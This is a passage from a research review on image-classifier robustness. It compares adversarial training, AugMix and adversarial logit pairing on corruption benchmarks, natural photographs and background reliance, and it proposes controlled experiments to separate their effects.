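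$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_0\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_1\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_2\,\|\,M]\big)$$

Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on both copies. The average of the three probabilities is 0.7, and the loss is about 0.05. Unlike ALP's squared difference, this loss has a maximum value, so one pair of very different predictions cannot dominate a batch.

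The table gives the error of a WideResNet, in per cent, as they added each component.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| Random edits | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| Random edits and consistency loss | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Mixed edits | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Mixed edits and consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

The consistency loss helped every time, by 1.9 to 3.9 points. The mixed image edits helped far more, accounting for 13.8 of the 15.7 points AugMix gained on CIFAR-10-C and 13.5 of the 17.4 it gained on CIFAR-100-C.

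The confusion in the stability-training comparison probably applies here too. The full method applies a classification loss only to the original image. The version without the consistency loss must apply one to the edited images, or they would have no effect on training.

Chun and colleagues came closest to directly ablating ALP on corruptions. Pairing lowered their error on CIFAR-100-C by about two points, which is similar to the effect of the consistency loss in AugMix. However, they measured error, while ALP's most striking result was on prediction flips.

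Pairing can also be applied deeper in a network than its outputs. Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025) do this in *AR2* by aligning maps of the image regions that a network relies on. They found that matching the clean and corrupted maps directly worked less well than matching both to the maps of a frozen copy of the original network. ALP's penalty also matches clean and altered images directly, with both sets of outputs changing during training. But AR2 trains a separate network for each corruption and tests it on that same corruption, so its results cannot show whether pairing helps with unfamiliar changes.

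### A two-by-two test

The methods differ in whether the altered image is random or adversarial and whether the loss includes a pairing penalty. All four combinations have published results. The table shows how much each method lowered flips relative to a comparison network.

| Altered image | Without pairing | With pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21% (patches of noise, ImageNet-P) | 2% (stability training, ImageNet-P); 35% (AugMix, ImageNet-P) |
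| Adversarial | 49% (adversarial training, CIFAR-10-P) | 41% (ALP, Tiny ImageNet-P) |

The adversarial row has the larger numbers, and neither row shows a consistent benefit from pairing. The table doesn't support much more than that, because the datasets and networks differ and the results depend heavily on the kind of random change, with one cell ranging from 2% to 35%.

A proper test would start all four arms from the same ordinary network, keep the classification loss on both the clean and the altered images throughout, and vary only the two choices. It would train each arm several times and measure flips on Tiny ImageNet-P and accuracy on Tiny ImageNet-C.

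The arms should also have the same clean accuracy. The researchers could train each arm at several strengths and compare the versions whose clean accuracy is, say, 50%. Matching the random and adversarial changes by length would be unfair, because random noise of the same length as an attack barely affects a network.

If the flip probabilities were 9% for random images, 8% for random images with pairing, 6% for adversarial images and 5% for adversarial images with pairing, then adversarial images would lower the flip probability by three percentage points and pairing would lower it by one. If the results were instead 9%, 9%, 9% and 5%, neither would help alone, and the improvement would come from ALP's combination of the two.

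Two more experimental arms could test the effect of logit size. One would penalise the size of the logits directly, without pairing, until they were as small as ALP's. The other would use Liu and colleagues' penalty, which a network cannot lower by shrinking its logits.

### When the network learns

Two recent papers point to the order in which a network learns, a factor that this test would miss. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared how much accuracy networks lose to corruption at different depths. AugMix reduced the loss in the deep layers and left the first layers almost unchanged.

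They also found that the first layers respond most consistently to corrupted images early in training, and less consistently later. Freezing those layers partway through training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%, and resetting them to an earlier state raised it to 43.1%. Neither method used adversarial images or a pairing penalty.

In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025) train a network on CIFAR-10 using heavily blurred images for 13 epochs, less blurred ones for 27, and mostly sharp ones for the remaining 160. They report that this lowers the error on corrupted images and improves accuracy under common adversarial attacks, but slightly reduces accuracy on clean images. If so, both kinds of robustness can improve without adversarial training, which fits the idea that reliance on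 fine detail contributes to both kinds of failure.

This matters for ALP because the released network was trained on ImageNet before it was fine-tuned. A two-by-two test should therefore include one set of networks trained from scratch.

### Hundreds of networks

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparisons of two to five networks. Li and colleagues tested 706, 187 of them from RobustBench or other published work. These included both convolutional networks and vision transformers. They tested the networks on the 15 common corruptions, on several newly collected sets of photographs, and against attacks not used in the networks' training.

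Their headline correlations are very high, but they answer a different question from the one that divides the three views. They relate accuracy under attack on standard images to accuracy under attack on corrupted images. For CIFAR-10 networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the fitted line is

$$\text{attacked accuracy, corrupted} = 0.79 \times \text{attacked accuracy, standard} - 4.16$$

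with an $R^2$ of 0.98. A network with 60% accuracy under attack would be expected to keep about 43% if the images were corrupted first. Fog and contrast again did the most damage of the corruptions, lowering attacked accuracy by 30 and 32 points on average, compared with 8 to 12 for the three kinds of noise.

The views differ on whether a network that resists attacks better also classifies corrupted images better when nobody attacks it. Li and colleagues list figures for 20 leading CIFAR-10 networks, and these figures allow a rough answer. The table shows five of those networks and two others trained to handle corruptions instead of attacks. "Changed images" is the average of a network's accuracy on corrupted images and its accuracy on other photograph sets.

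| Network | Clean | Changed images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 2023 | 95.23 | 79.09 | 69.50 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 93.25 | 76.04 | 70.76 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 88.74 | 70.68 | 66.24 |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 89.69 | 71.57 | 59.80 |
| Wong and colleagues, 2020 | 83.34 | 64.96 | 43.33 |
| Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2021 (corruptions) | 96.56 | 83.54 | 1.00 |
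| Kireev and colleagues, 2022 (corruptions) | 94.75 | 80.39 | 0.16 |

Across the 20 adversarially trained networks, accuracy on changed images correlates strongly with accuracy under attack (0.88), but even more strongly with clean accuracy (0.995). With clean accuracy held constant, the correlation with accuracy under attack turns negative, at about −0.4, which is not clearly different from zero with only 20 networks. Better defended networks do tend to be more accurate on changed images, but apparently because they are better classifiers in general. In the third and fourth rows, for example, Gowal's network is more than six points more accurate under attack than Carmon's, but slightly less accurate on changed images.

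The two networks trained for corruptions have the highest accuracy on corrupted images but almost none under attack. RobustBench ranks networks for corruptions and attacks separately, and these results show why one ranking cannot replace the other. One of the two networks comes from Kireev and colleagues, so training with small perturbations, which helps with corruptions, evidently does not protect against an attack at the standard budget.

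*Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) reports that, across many adversarially trained network designs, accuracy under attack correlated fairly well with accuracy on every severe corruption except contrast. The comparison does not separate clean accuracy from adversarial robustness, so the correlation may have the same explanation as the 0.88 and is not clear support for the first view.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) also examined how adversarial robustness relates to performance on changed data, and found a linear trend. On the page for their own benchmark, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) object that this trend was based on 39 networks, all of two related designs, and three kinds of change. Their own collection is far broader, but the trend still weakened for noise, fog and contrast when they left out the poorer networks. The best networks depart most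 from the trend, so it may not be a reliable guide to future ones.

### Real photographs

Noise and fog added by a program are artificial. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks on unaltered photographs from new sources and found that robustness to artificial changes hardly predicted robustness to these photographs. On ImageNetV2, a new test set built to copy the original, effective robustness had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. Both kinds of robustness may therefore not carry over to newly collected photographs.

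Adversarial training does better on video. One test scored each network on its worst prediction among up to 20 frames around a chosen frame, all of which look alike to people. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. This resembles the ImageNet-P result, since neighbouring frames differ only slightly.

But the adversarially trained networks had a relative robustness of −8.5 points. They lost less accuracy than ordinary networks when the worst frame replaced the chosen one, but still classified fewer of the worst frames correctly. On a second video set, the two averages were +4.9 and −0.7.

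The one clear success is on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. A network with the feature denoising of Xie and colleagues had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 on this dataset, so it was better by both measures. The same method lost ten points on ImageNet-C. A painting keeps an object's overall shape but changes its texture, which may suit a network that relies little on fine detail.

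Reliance on backgrounds is a weakness that ImageNet-C cannot reveal, because adding fog to a photo of a water bird still leaves the bird over water. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) tested 20 adversarially trained networks on five datasets and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did.

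Their explanation uses a linear model. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can change its output by at most $\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$, where $\theta$ is the list of weights and the norm $q$ depends on the norm that limits the attack. If the object and the background usually carry the same signal, the model can put a weight of 1 on the object, or 0.5 on each. The table gives the attacker's effect for $\varepsilon = 1$.

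| Norm limiting the attack | Object only | Object and background |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $\ell_2$ | 1 | 0.71 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 1 | 1 |

If a model uses the background as well as the object, an attacker with an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ budget has to spread the change over two features, so adversarial training encourages the model to use the background. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change both features fully, so using the background weakens the attack only if the background signal is larger. If it is ten times larger, a background weight of 0.05 gives the same output as before, and the attacker's effect falls from 1 to 0.55.

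Moayeri and colleagues found that networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks relied more on backgrounds. The exceptions that Wang and colleagues found at small $\ell_\infty$ budgets are also compatible with this account, because the relative strength of the two features mattered there too.

### Newer and larger networks

Much of the evidence for a conflict comes from networks that had lost a lot of accuracy on clean images, such as the ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues tested, which had lost almost 15 points. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same design and found an average gap in clean accuracy of 8.5 points. The ten most robust classify 77.9% of clean images correctly on average, compared with 60.5% for that ResNet-50. If clean accuracy explains most of the loss on ImageNet-C, as the ratio suggests, these ten networks should lose much less on it,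 though their loss from fog may not be smaller.

Ordinary training has also improved. *Suppress and Diversify* reports a mean corruption error of 66.5 for a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe and 53.6 for ConvNeXt-base, a larger and newer design, compared with 76.7 for the older ResNet-50. A newly defended network has to beat these baselines to show that adversarial training helps with corruptions.

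To separate the effects of clean accuracy and adversarial robustness on performance under common corruptions, researchers would need to train several large networks, including transformers, with and without adversarial training on the same data. They should vary the amount of training data and the perturbation budget separately. More training data tends to raise both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, which is why their effects are so hard to separate in the 20 CIFAR-10 networks. A larger perturbation budget usually lowers clean accuracy and raises accuracy under attack. With both kinds of variation, a regression for each corruption could estimate how much adversarial robustness adds at a given clean accuracy.

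If the first view is right, adversarial robustness should still help with noise after the correction. If the second is right, it should give no benefit overall and do harm on fog and contrast. If the third is right, the benefit should rise and then fall as the budget grows. The researchers would also need to analyse each budget separately to see this pattern, because a straight-line regression would not show it.
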